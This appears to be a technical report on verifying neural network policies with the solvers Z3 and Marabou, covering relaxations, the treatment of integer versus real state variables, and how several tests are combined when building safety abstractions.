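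NP-completeness also requires that a proposed solution be quick to check, and the proof of this part had a gap too. Katz and colleagues take the input values as the solution to be checked, but a real-valued input might need too many digits to write down. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) closes the gap by guessing the activation cases instead, one bit per ReLU. The rest is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. The gap doesn't arise for integer state variables with fixed bounds, because their values are short. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) also repairs flaws in the earlier proofs, and states that there is no reason to doubt the result itself.

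Restricting the shape of the network does not help much. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification stays coNP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. (The "co" appears because verification means showing that no violation exists.) The real-valued problem becomes easier without ReLUs. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains, it reduces to linear programming if every neuron just outputs its weighted sum. An exact test would still be hard in general, because deciding whether linear constraints have an integer solution is NP-complete even without a network. The exact test is therefore hard for two separate reasons, the ReLUs and the integers, and Marabou's relaxed test removes only the second.

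### General SMT solvers on neural networks

Pulina and Tacchella applied general SMT solvers to neural networks in work published in 2010 and 2012, well before Reluplex. Their networks used sigmoid activations, which are smooth curves. They replaced each curve with a piecewise-linear approximation, gave the result to an SMT solver, and refined the approximation whenever the solver returned a spurious counterexample. According to Katz and colleagues, this method could handle networks with at most 20 hidden neurons.

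Katz and colleagues then compared the solvers directly in 2017, using two of the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks and eight simple queries about whether some output could reach a given value. Every query was satisfiable, so a solver only had to find one suitable input. Each solver had four hours per query.

| Solver | Type | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | general SMT | 0 of 8 | – |
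| CVC4 | general SMT | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | general SMT | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | general SMT | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | linear and mixed-integer programming | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | built for ReLU networks | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLU. Gurobi's results suggest that case splits are a large part of the problem. Although Gurobi uses fast floating-point arithmetic, its logs show that it timed out whenever it needed a case split and finished quickly when it didn't. The inputs in this comparison were real numbers, so integer domains did not contribute to Z3's failure.

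The results come from solvers from 2017 and a small sample of eight queries on two networks. Z3's developers have since written a new arithmetic solver, and Bjørner and Nachmanson report that it outperforms the old one on the main benchmark sets. But those benchmarks are general arithmetic problems, and the new solver still uses exact fractions and has no built-in ReLU.

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann later used Z3 for policy queries with integer inputs. Their networks are smaller than the ACAS Xu networks, with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, but Z3 alone was still too slow to build most of their abstractions. It became more useful when they removed if-then-else expressions before calling it, because each removal leaves the SAT engine with one fewer choice. If the constraints already imply that a neuron's weighted sum h is never negative, the expression becomes z = h, and if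 they imply that h is never positive, it becomes z = 0.

Small groups of states make this simplification more likely because h is less likely to change sign within them. In the running example, both neurons can be on either side of zero when x ranges from 0 to 3. In the group {2, 3}, h₁ is between 1 and 3 and h₂ is between −3 and −1, so both cases are fixed. The same is true in {0, 1} with the signs reversed. A transition test from either group therefore contains no case split, and only one combination needs checking instead of four. In larger networks, finding such bounds for every neuron takes additional computation, and Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann use Marabou for this.

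## How Marabou decides queries over real numbers

In this pairing, the over-approximation comes from the real-valued query, not from Marabou, which is designed to be complete for ReLU queries over the reals. Marabou also uses approximations while solving, but apart from rounding errors, it can always remove the error they introduce by splitting the query into cases where each ReLU is either active or inactive.

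### Repairing ReLUs before splitting on them

*Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) describes a Marabou query as a list of variables with three kinds of constraints: linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and activation constraints such as ReLU. Each hidden neuron contributes two variables, its weighted sum h and its output z. This separation goes back to Reluplex and allows the values of h and z to temporarily violate the activation constraint during the search.

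The search first ignores the ReLUs and uses a linear programming engine to look for values that satisfy the equations and the bounds. If there are none, the full query has no solution either. If the engine finds some, the solver compares each z with ReLU(h). If they are all equal, the values are a witness. Otherwise Reluplex picks a violated ReLU and repairs it by changing either h or z. The repair may break a linear constraint, so the linear engine runs again.

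In the running example, the question is whether the policy ever chooses a, which it does if n_b = u₁ + u₂ is below 1/2. This time x can be any real number from 0 to 3. One possible run takes two steps:

| Step | x | h₁ | u₁ | h₂ | u₂ | n_b | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the linear constraints | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | second ReLU |
| Lower h₂ to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

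In the first row, u₂ should be ReLU(3) = 3 but is 0. The linear constraints don't rule this out, since they only require u₁ and u₂ to be non-negative and add up to less than 1/2. The solver can repair the second ReLU by lowering h₂ to 0. Because h₂ = 3 − 2x, this moves x to 1.5, and h₁ also becomes 0. Both ReLUs now hold, and the solver returns x = 1.5 as a witness. At this input the policy does choose a, with outputs n_a = 1/2 and n_b = 0. Z3 found the same query unsatisfiable for integer x, and both answers are correct.

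The run needed no case split, but in other queries, repairs to two constraints can keep undoing each other. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five, creating one subproblem for each of its two activation cases. The query is unsatisfiable only if every subproblem is. No branch can split on the same neuron twice, so the search always terminates. In the worst case, each branch fixes every activation case and leaves an ordinary linear program to solve, but the solver is designed to need far fewer splits.

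One property tested on the ACAS Xu networks states that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, and the solver timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, whereas a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, so most branches ended long before the solver had split on every neuron.

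### Bounds that settle activation cases

Much of this saving comes from bounds on the neurons. As with Z3, if the bounds show that h cannot be negative, the neuron is active, and if they show that h cannot be positive, it is inactive. In either case, Marabou does not need to split on that neuron.

The simplest way to obtain bounds is interval propagation, which computes the range of each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. With x between 0 and 3, both h₁ and h₂ lie between −3 and 3, so both cases remain possible. Bounds also propagate backwards from the output. Since u₁ and u₂ are non-negative and their sum is at most 1/2, neither can exceed 1/2. So h₁ and h₂ can't exceed 1/2 either, and x must lie between 1.25 and 1.75. This takes a few additions and no search. If x had to be an integer, a solver could stop here and return "unsatisfiable", but Marabou must continue because x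 is a real number.

Splits also produce new bounds. If the solver splits on the first neuron and tries the active case, then 2x − 3 ≥ 0, so x ≥ 1.5. This bound makes 3 − 2x at most 0, so the second neuron is inactive. The first neuron's inactive case also settles the second neuron, which leaves two subproblems instead of four. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

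Interval propagation has a weakness: it forgets how neurons depend on each other. Take the toy network from the first part of this report,

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5),

with x between 1.5 and 3. Both neurons are active. The first has outputs from 0.5 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1.5, so interval propagation puts f between −2.5 and 2. The upper end would need the first neuron at its maximum while the second is at its minimum, which no single x achieves. Symbolic propagation keeps the formulas instead of only the ranges. It finds f = (x − 1) − 2(x − 1.5) = 2 − x, which lies between −1 and 0.5.

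The tighter symbolic bounds can show whether a neuron in the next layer is active or inactive. If that layer contained the neuron ReLU(f(x) − 1), the interval bounds would put its weighted sum between −3.5 and 1, so the neuron could be either. The symbolic bounds would put the sum between −2 and −0.5, so the neuron must be inactive.

### The triangle relaxation

Symbolic propagation is this simple only while every neuron's case is known. For a neuron that may be in either case, no single linear formula gives the output, so verifiers replace the ReLU with a region that linear inequalities can describe. If h has a lower bound l below zero and an upper bound u above zero, the inequalities are:

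- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ h
- z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of z against h, the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU itself forms the two lower sides, and the third inequality gives the upper side, a straight line between the ReLU's endpoints. The triangle is an over-approximation because it contains every correct pair of h and z as well as many incorrect ones.

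The area of the triangle is −l·u/2, so it shrinks quickly as the bounds tighten. For h₁ between −3 and 3, the third inequality is z ≤ (h₁ + 3)/2 and the area is 4.5. Working backwards from the output narrowed h₁ to between −0.5 and 0.5, which reduces the area to 0.125.

A linear program can use all three inequalities for every neuron at once, but a solver may need to run a separate program for each bound it tightens. DeepPoly, a method that needs less computation, keeps only one lower and one upper line per neuron and substitutes them backwards through the layers. The upper line is the top of the triangle. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) explains that the lower bound z ≥ αh is valid for any α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives the triangle's two lower sides.

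The choice of α can matter a good deal. If x ranges from 0 to 3 in the toy network, the true maximum of f is 0.5. The different methods give these upper bounds:

| Method | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 2 |
| One lower line, α = 0 | 2 |
| One lower line, α = 1 | 3 |
| One lower line, α = 1/3 | 1 |
| Linear program with both triangles | 1 |
| The same, after splitting on the first neuron | 0.5 |

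Now suppose we query whether f can reach 0.6. The relaxed problem has a false solution at x = 1.5, where the first neuron's output is 1 instead of 0.5. This point lies in both triangles, so a better α cannot exclude it, but splitting on the first neuron can. If that neuron is inactive, f is at most 0, and if it is active, f is at most 0.5. Both subproblems are unsatisfiable, so the query is too, without a split on the second neuron. Backward propagation would make even the first split unnecessary, because f can only reach 0.6 if the first neuron's output is at least 0.6, which already makes the neuron active.

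### From Reluplex to Marabou 2.0

Reluplex was a proof of concept for ReLU networks that relied on GLPK, an external linear programming solver. The first version of Marabou, from 2019, had its own simplex engine and accepted other piecewise-linear functions, such as the maximum of several values. It also stored the network's layout, which let it tighten bounds by symbolic propagation, whereas Reluplex had tightened them using one constraint at a time.

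Marabou also gained a divide-and-conquer mode. The solver first tries a query with a short time limit. If time runs out, it splits the input region and tries each part with a longer limit. Smaller regions give tighter bounds. In the running example, splitting the range of x at 1.5 settles both neurons in both halves. The mode can therefore save time on a single processor, but it is mainly used to spread the parts over many.

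Marabou 2.0, which Wu and colleagues described in 2024, changed most of the search, including how the solver represents a case split. For each ReLU it adds a variable a = z − h with the bound a ≥ 0. The active case is then the bound a ≤ 0, and the inactive case is z ≤ 0. Splitting and backtracking now change only bounds, so the simplex engine doesn't have to rebuild its table as it would if they added equations. This cut the engine's running time by more than half.

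A larger change replaced the procedure that repaired one ReLU after another. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepSoI, the new default, which minimises the total violation of all ReLUs within the relaxed problem. Since z ≥ 0 and z ≥ h both hold in the triangle, a ReLU is satisfied exactly when z equals 0 or h, so the smaller of z and z − h measures how far it is from being satisfied. The sum of these distances over all neurons is zero only if every ReLU is satisfied.

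This sum is not linear, because each term is a minimum. DeepSoI picks one of the two expressions for each neuron, minimises the resulting linear sum, and changes some of the picks at random if the result is still above zero. In the running example, picking u₁ and u₂ gives the sum u₁ + u₂, which reaches its minimum of 0 only at x = 1.5, so this search can end at the same witness as the repair procedure. When the solver has to split, it splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the sum. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure in practice.

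Marabou 2.0's network-level reasoner, which handles the network's layout, offers seven ways to compute bounds, from interval propagation to mixed-integer programming. The default is DeepPoly. The reasoner runs again whenever the search reaches a new state, because every split tightens some bounds from which others follow. It can also work out the layout from the constraints alone, so when a query contains several copies of a policy linked by the system's moves, it can treat the whole chain as one long network. Queries that search for infinite loops in a robot's navigation have this form.

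When solving in parallel, Marabou 2.0 by default divides the input ranges if there are at most ten inputs and splits on activation cases otherwise. The Racetrack policies have four inputs, so the default is to divide their ranges. A second mode gives every processor the same query with a different random seed, which makes sense because DeepSoI's search is partly random.

Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, allowing each query one processor core and one hour. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. On one robot-loop query, the time for an "unsatisfiable" answer fell from 1,037 seconds to 56, but on another, the time to find a witness rose from 17 seconds to 71. Times for satisfiable queries vary more because the solver needs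 only one witness and may find it early by chance.

### Clause learning and joint relaxations

Reluplex had only a limited form of the clause learning that Z3 uses. If a contradiction followed from the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex could undo the last three immediately, but it did not keep a clause to prevent the same mistake elsewhere. In 2024, Wu and colleagues were still working on full clause learning for Marabou.

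The verifier *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) assigns each ReLU a true-or-false variable for whether it is active and uses CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, to search over these variables. Marabou plays the role of Z3's arithmetic solver.

The clauses come from the proofs that Marabou can produce for "unsatisfiable" answers. Such a proof is a weighted sum of the equations that contradicts the bounds on the variables. PICID looks up where each of those bounds came from and includes only the ones that depend on a split in the clause. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, an earlier paper from 2025, suggested using proofs this way.

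The toy query f ≥ 0.6 shows why this helps. If the first neuron is inactive, its output is 0 and the second neuron's output is at least 0, so f cannot be positive. This contradiction depends only on the split on the first neuron. The clause would therefore state only that the first neuron is active, and would hold throughout the search, even if the search had already fixed the cases of twenty other neurons in a larger network.

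Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format, using four sets of benchmarks. On the queries that all configurations solved, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast for unsatisfiable queries. For satisfiable queries the factor ranged from 0.66 to 2.9, so PICID was slower on one set. Within 90 minutes per query, PICID solved 137 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and Marabou solved 122. With 16 cores, PICID solved 155. PICID handles a narrower range of problems than Marabou because it accepts only ReLU activations and has no built-in support for disjunctions. It also leaves out the symbolic bound methods that make the fastest verifiers fast.

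Learned clauses can also be reused from one query to the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) calls a query a refinement of an earlier one if it concerns the same network and its sets of allowed inputs and outputs are subsets of the earlier ones. Any solution of the refinement also solves the earlier query, so every clause learned from the earlier query remains valid for the refinement. When a new predicate divides a group of states in two, a transition test from either half with the same operator and target is a refinement of the test from the whole group. A verifier that builds an abstraction step by step could therefore reuse many of its learned clauses.

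Shmuel and Katz improve the relaxation instead. Triangles bound each neuron separately and lose any relationship between neurons, a limit known as the convex relaxation barrier. Linear bounds on several neurons at once can be tighter, but computing them for a whole network is slow. Shmuel and Katz therefore choose two or three neurons in one layer and add joint bounds only for those. In their worked example, DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15 on a network's output, which is not enough to prove that the output is never negative. Eight joint bounds on two neurons raise the lower bound to 0.1, which completes the proof without a split.

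They added the method to Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries for networks that classify handwritten digits, with a limit of almost four hours per query. It solved 301 queries, compared with 202 for Marabou with DeepPoly alone. A version that computed joint bounds for nearly all neurons solved only 94, because computing the bounds took too long. Marabou with DeepPoly alone was often faster on easy queries. This could matter for policy abstractions, which need a very large number of tests, many of which may be easy.

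### What a query may contain

Marabou reads networks mainly in ONNX, a common exchange format, and properties in VNN-LIB, the standard format for neural network verification. Neither format is designed to describe the moves of a surrounding system, but users can add variables and linear constraints for these moves through the Python and C++ interfaces. A transition test can thus include a variable for x′, the equation x′ = x + 1 and the bounds of the target group.

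Wu and colleagues list twelve kinds of non-linear constraints that Marabou 2.0 supports. The complete search covers eight of them, all piecewise linear: ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value, sign, maximum, rounding, clipping and disjunctions of linear constraints. For the other four, which include sigmoid and softmax, Marabou can compute bounds but has no complete procedure. Disjunctions are useful for policies with applicability filtering.

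Every bound in a Marabou query includes its endpoint, so a query cannot directly express a strict inequality such as n_b < 1/2. The solver's own rules have the same problem. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adds the sign function and writes the case b < 0 as b ≤ −ε, where ε is a small positive constant.

A user can encode the choice of action as either n_b ≤ 1/2 or n_b ≤ 1/2 − ε. The first version admits ties. In the run above, the solver could have repaired the second ReLU by raising u₂ to 3. That makes n_b too large, so the linear engine would lower u₂ to 1/2. Adjusting h₂ to match then gives x = 1.25, where both outputs are exactly 1/2 and the strict query has no solution. The second version excludes this tie, but it also excludes every valid solution where the outputs differ by less than ε. An over-approximate test must not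 miss a transition, so it has to use the first version.

Marabou has no integer variables. In the form of query that Isac presented in July 2026, a variable has a lower and an upper bound but no restriction to whole numbers, and version 2.0's constraint list contains no integer type. In principle, the disjunction "x = 0 or x = 1 or x = 2 or x = 3" would make the running example exact. But the solver would then have to split over the values of every state variable as well as over the ReLUs, and a variable with a hundred values would add a hundred cases.

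## Relaxing integer state variables to real numbers

Marabou has no integer variables, so Vinzent and Hoffmann give it a relaxed version of the transition test, in which each state variable may take any real value between its lower and upper bound. In the complete encoding, the relaxed test differs from the exact test only in the two rows for the domains before and after the move, which no longer require integers. Other queries about the policy, such as whether it ever chooses a given action, can be relaxed in the same way.

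The relaxation introduces error only by allowing non-integer values in the state before the move. Updates are linear expressions with integer coefficients, so if the state before the move is all integers, the state after it is too.

If the relaxed test is unsatisfiable, so is the exact test. The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose the exact test has a solution.
2. Every integer between a variable's bounds is also a real number between them, and the other constraints are the same, so this solution also satisfies the relaxed test.
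3. Therefore, if the relaxed test has no solution, the exact test has none either.

The proof requires only that the relaxed test keep every solution of the exact test. Adding constraints that remove non-integer solutions is therefore safe, as long as they keep all the integer ones.

The converse is false. In the running example, the policy chooses a only for x strictly between 1.25 and 1.75, so the query "does the policy ever choose a?" has real solutions, such as x = 1.5, but no integer ones.

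### Writing negated predicates for integers

The transition test is more specific. It asks whether a can take the system from the group where x ≥ 2 is false to the group where it is true. The relaxed answer depends on how the query expresses "not x ≥ 2":

| Source group | Relaxed test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x < 2 | satisfiable | at x = 1.5 the policy chooses a, and the move leads to x′ = 2.5 |
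| x ≤ 1 | unsatisfiable | the policy chooses a only if x is above 1.25 |

Both versions are sound because they agree on the integers, but which one is used can determine whether a safety proof succeeds. Suppose the system starts at x = 0 and x = 3 is unsafe. With x < 2, the abstraction contains a false transition from the start group {0, 1} to the unsafe group {2, 3}. Using x ≤ 1 instead removes that transition, and the relaxed tests alone are then enough to prove the policy safe.

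In general, a sum of integers with integer coefficients is an integer, so the negation of "the sum is at least c" is "the sum is at most c − 1". Vinzent and Hoffmann adopted this form in 2021 because they wanted to express every negated predicate in their constraint language, which has only ≤, = and ≥. For the same reason, they excluded equalities as predicates. The negation of x = 2 is "x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3", which is not a single linear constraint. The predicates x ≥ 2 and x ≥ 3 can replace x = 2, since x equals 2 exactly when the first is true and the second is false.

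Each predicate written this way removes a strip of non-integer points from the relaxed test. For x ≥ 2, the strip is the set of values between 1 and 2, which now belong to neither group. If a variable ranges from 0 to 34, its real interval has length 34, and each predicate of the form x ≥ c removes a length of 1. With all 34 such predicates, only the 35 integers remain, each in its own group. If the predicates separate the values of every variable in this way, the relaxed test is exact.

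A true-or-false variable needs only one predicate. The Blocksworld benchmark has several such variables, including one for each block that records whether nothing is on top of it. Without a predicate on that variable, the relaxed test allows the value 0.5, which is neither true nor false. The predicate "the variable is at least 1" separates the values into two groups, one containing only 0 and the other only 1.

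More predicates therefore make the relaxation more precise, but their position also matters. The predicate x ≥ 1 gives the groups {0} and {1, 2, 3}, and the troublesome values around 1.5 lie inside the second group. The relaxed test therefore gives a false transition by a from that group to itself. The predicate x ≥ 3 gives the groups {0, 1, 2} and {3}. The values around 1.5 also lie inside a group here, but every relaxed transition test for a is unsatisfiable. If the target is {0, 1, 2}, then x′ ≤ 2 and so x ≤ 1, and if the target is {3}, then x′ ≥ 3 and so x ≥ 2. The gap between 2 and 3 after the move thus rules out values between 1 and 2 before it.

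### When the relaxation loses precision

The predicates in Vinzent and Hoffmann's experiments compare a single variable with a constant, so each group is a box whose corners are states. Suppose that every neuron keeps the same activation case throughout the box, so that the network's outputs are linear there, and that the policy chooses b at every corner. Then the difference n_b − n_a is positive at every corner, and since a linear function on a box takes its smallest value at a corner, the difference is positive everywhere in the box. The policy therefore can't choose a at any real point in the box, and every relaxed test for a is correctly unsatisfiable. Both groups in the running example, {0, 1} and {2, 3}, meet these conditions.

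Without the predicate, the conditions fail because both neurons change their activation case at x = 1.5. The policy chooses b at 1 and at 2, but n_b drops to 0 between them. Training on states alone does not prevent this, since the network never receives 1.5 as an input.

With three or more actions, a false witness can appear even if the network is linear. Let x range from 0 to 1, with the outputs

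n_a = 0.6, n_b = 1 − x and n_c = x.

The policy chooses b at x = 0 and c at the neighbouring state x = 1. Between them, at x = 0.5, the outputs for b and c are both 0.5, so the policy chooses a third action, a.

A group's size affects the accuracy of a relaxed transition test in two opposite ways. The test is wrong only if no state in the group allows the move but some point between the states does. A wide group contains more points where this could happen, but also more states, and a single state that allows the move makes the "satisfiable" answer correct. The risk of error is therefore greatest for actions that the policy rarely or never chooses in the group. Still, Vinzent and Hoffmann found that the relaxed tests became more precise as they added predicates.

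Equality constraints can cause errors that don't depend on the network. If a guard requires x = y and x + y = 3, the only real solution is x = y = 1.5, so there is no integer solution. Bounds on single variables can't cause such errors on their own, because an interval with integer endpoints contains those endpoints. An exact test without the network can detect these errors and is much easier to solve than an exact test with the network. In Racetrack, Vinzent and Hoffmann found transitions that passed the relaxed test with the network but failed an exact Z3 test without it. They suggest that the precision of their abstraction may come from using both tests.

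### How other approximations differ

Relaxing the state variables is one of several ways to simplify a query about a neural network. These methods change different parts of the query, and one of them is not an over-approximation.

| Approximation | What it enlarges | Does "unsatisfiable" carry over? | Why a witness may be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued state variables | the set of inputs | yes | the input is not a state |
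| Relaxed ReLUs | the outputs a neuron can have for a given input | yes | the network computes a different output for that input |
| Smaller abstract network | the value of the output that must stay below a limit | yes | the original network's output is lower |
| Real-valued model of a quantized network | nothing, since it is a different function | no | rounding changes the output |

Relaxing a ReLU, for example with the triangle that Marabou uses, does not change which inputs are allowed. Running the network on the witness's input therefore reveals any error the relaxation introduced, and splitting on the neuron removes it. When the state variables are relaxed, the witness can be a state such as x = 1.5, which is not an integer, and running the network on it only confirms that the policy chooses action a there.

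#### A smaller network

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) checks whether a single network output can exceed a limit c. Many other properties, including comparisons of several outputs, can be put into this form by adding a few neurons. The method builds a smaller network whose output is at least as large as the original's for every input. If the smaller network's output never exceeds c, the original's doesn't either.

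The method shrinks the network by merging neurons, which is safe only for neurons that influence the output in the same way. It therefore first splits each hidden neuron into as many as four copies. The outgoing weights of each copy all have the same sign, and an increase in the copy's value pushes the final output in only one direction. The method can then merge copies of the same kind within a layer. If higher values raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of each pair of outgoing weights. In one of the paper's examples,

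8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) becomes 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂).

x₁ and x₂ are outputs of earlier ReLUs, so they are never negative, and the new expression is never smaller than the old one. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the value rises from 40 to 48. With a limit of 45, this input would be a counterexample for the merged network but not for the original. If running the original network shows that a counterexample is false, the method splits a merged neuron and repeats the query. In the worst case it restores the original network, so it terminates whenever the underlying solver does.

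Elboher and colleagues used Marabou as the solver and tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks. The abstract networks that settled the queries averaged 269 neurons, only 13% fewer than the 310 in the original networks. The method was still significantly faster than Marabou alone in most cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the proof-writing version of Marabou to abstract networks that another tool, CORA, generates.

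A verifier could combine this method with relaxed state variables. Each approximation keeps all the solutions of the query it replaces, so if the combined query is unsatisfiable, the exact query is too.

#### A quantized network

Quantization converts a network's weights and intermediate results into low-precision integers so the network can run on small devices. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) defines it using a scale factor that converts each stored integer back into the number it represents. The integers are therefore inside the network, whereas in a policy's exact test only the state variables are integers. A real-valued model of a quantized network omits the rounding, which can add or remove solutions.

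In the running example, suppose a device rounds every value to the nearest whole number, with halves rounding up. The constant output n_a = 1/2 becomes 1. At x = 1 and x = 2, n_b is also 1, so the two actions tie. If the program resolves ties in favour of a, the policy chooses a in both states, and the system can move from 1 to 2. But both the exact test and the relaxed test with x ≤ 1 rule out this transition for the real-valued network.

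In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) constructed a network with four hidden neurons in which more precision does not always improve robustness. Around one input, the network's decision is robust if the arithmetic keeps one or three binary digits after the point, but not if it keeps two. The three-digit results match those of the real-valued network, so a proof that the real-valued network is robust would not hold for the two-digit version. All the weights are exact even with one digit, so the effect comes entirely from rounding intermediate results.

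They also tested a larger network, an 890-neuron classifier of handwritten digits, at precisions from 6 to 10 bits. Reluplex, which analyses the real-valued network, sometimes gave wrong answers about the quantized versions. These errors became more frequent as the number of bits fell.

A bound on the rounding error can make the real-valued model usable again. Suppose rounding changes each output by at most e for every input in the group. If the quantized policy chooses a, then n_a ≥ n_b − 2e must hold in the real-valued network, because both outputs can shift by up to e. A query with this weaker condition is an over-approximation, so if it is unsatisfiable, so is the query for the quantized policy. In the rounding example, e is 1/2 and the weaker condition is n_b ≤ 3/2. The state x = 1 satisfies it, so the query no longer misses the transition. *QEBVerif* (2022) presents a sound and complete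 method for verifying such error bounds.

The alternative is to encode the device's arithmetic exactly, as Giacobbe and colleagues do with a bit-vector SMT solver. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete for quantized networks at a fixed precision, so in this theoretical sense verifying them is no harder than verifying real-valued networks.

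### What a non-integer witness can be used for

The relaxed test can return witnesses that describe impossible states. In the Transport benchmark, for example, a witness could have 1.5 packages on the truck. Such a witness is not a counterexample, so it doesn't justify reporting the policy as unsafe.

A non-integer witness also doesn't show that the query is unsatisfiable over the integers, because the solver stops at the first solution it finds and there may be an integer solution elsewhere. Suppose we raise n_a in the running example from 1/2 to 2. The policy now chooses a for every x between 0.5 and 2.5, which includes the states 1 and 2. Marabou could still return x = 1.5, and if we treated the query as unsatisfiable because of this witness, we would wrongly conclude that the policy never chooses a.

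If a transition test returns a non-integer witness, the safe response is to keep the transition, because an extra transition can't produce a false proof. One configuration that Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested in 2022 always does this and never runs an exact test with the network.

Rounding the witness is useful only if one then checks the result. In the original example, rounding 1.5 gives 1 or 2, and the policy chooses b in both states. With n_a = 2, the policy chooses a in both states, and either one answers the exact query. If none of the rounded states satisfies the query, it remains unanswered because another integer state might. Checking every rounded state also requires many more checks in higher dimensions, since a witness with ten non-integer values rounds to 1,024 states.

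The non-integer value also shows where to divide the problem. The predicate x ≥ 2 separates the states into one group with x ≤ 1 and another with x ≥ 2, so 1.5 can't appear again as the starting value of x in any transition test. Branch and bound makes the same division within a single query, without adding a predicate to the whole abstraction.

The objection applies only because x is an integer. If x were continuous, 1.5 would be a possible state, and the relaxed test would be exact. Writing "not x ≥ 2" as x ≤ 1 would then be unsound, because it would leave out every state between 1 and 2. Vinzent and colleagues call continuous state variables an important direction for future work, and any such extension would have to negate predicates differently.

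## Combining the two solvers

Z3 copes well with integers but poorly with networks, and Marabou copes well with networks but has no integer variables. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann therefore run up to three tests for each possible transition, in this order:

1. a network-free test, in which Z3 checks the domains, both groups, the guard and the update but ignores the policy
2. the relaxed test, in which Marabou checks the full query with real-valued state variables
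3. the exact test, which checks the full query with integer state variables

If any test is unsatisfiable, the transition does not exist and the algorithm skips the remaining tests. If all three are satisfiable, the algorithm adds the transition to the abstraction.

Stopping early is safe because any solution of the exact test also satisfies the other two. The relaxed test keeps every integer solution, and the network-free test contains only some of the exact test's constraints.

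A "satisfiable" answer from either of these easier tests is inconclusive, because the network-free test may have found a state in which the policy chooses a different action, and Marabou's witness may not be a state.

In the running example, x is an integer from 0 to 3, action a adds 1 to x, action b leaves x unchanged, and the policy chooses a only for x between 1.25 and 1.75. The predicate x ≥ 2 gives two groups, so there are eight possible transitions:

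| Action | From | To | Deciding test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | relaxed | the policy never chooses a for x ≤ 1 |
| a | {0, 1} | {2, 3} | relaxed | the policy never chooses a for x ≤ 1 |
| a | {2, 3} | {2, 3} | relaxed | the policy never chooses a for x ≥ 2 |
| a | {2, 3} | {0, 1} | network-free | a never lowers x |
| b | {0, 1} | {2, 3} | network-free | b does not change x |
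| b | {2, 3} | {0, 1} | network-free | b does not change x |
| b | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | exact | the transition exists |
| b | {2, 3} | {2, 3} | exact | the transition exists |

Here the exact test only confirms transitions. Without the predicate, it also has to rule one out. All four states are then in one group, and the solvers check whether *a* can lead from that group back to itself. The network-free test is satisfiable, for example by x = 0, and the relaxed test is satisfiable by x = 1.5, so only the exact test shows that the transition does not exist.

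The order of the tests affects the running time but not the result. The network-free test comes first because it is small. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann use it in all their experiments because it never worsens performance. The exact test comes last because it is usually the slowest.

Both easier tests can end the sequence only with a "no". Ending it early with a "yes" requires an actual state that makes the move. Vinzent and Hoffmann suggested in 2021 that adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that produce a chosen output, could find such states. Another candidate is Z3's witness from the network-free test, an integer state in the right group whose move leads to the right target. Running the network on this state shows whether the policy chooses the move there. For the transition under b from {0, 1} to itself, Z3 might return x = 0. The policy chooses b there, so the transition exists,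 and neither Marabou nor an exact test is needed.

### Ruling out many transitions at once

Each test above covers one operator and one pair of groups. With m predicates, there can be up to 2ᵐ target groups for each source group and operator, so first checking whether the operator can lead to any group under the policy can save time. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann define three tests for this, none of which involves a specific target group. Each uses part of the full query, so passing it is necessary for a transition.

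| Test | Question about source group A | What an "unsatisfiable" answer rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Does the policy choose label l in some state of A? | every operator with label l, for every target |
| Applicability | Does the guard of operator o hold in some state of A? | operator o, for every target |
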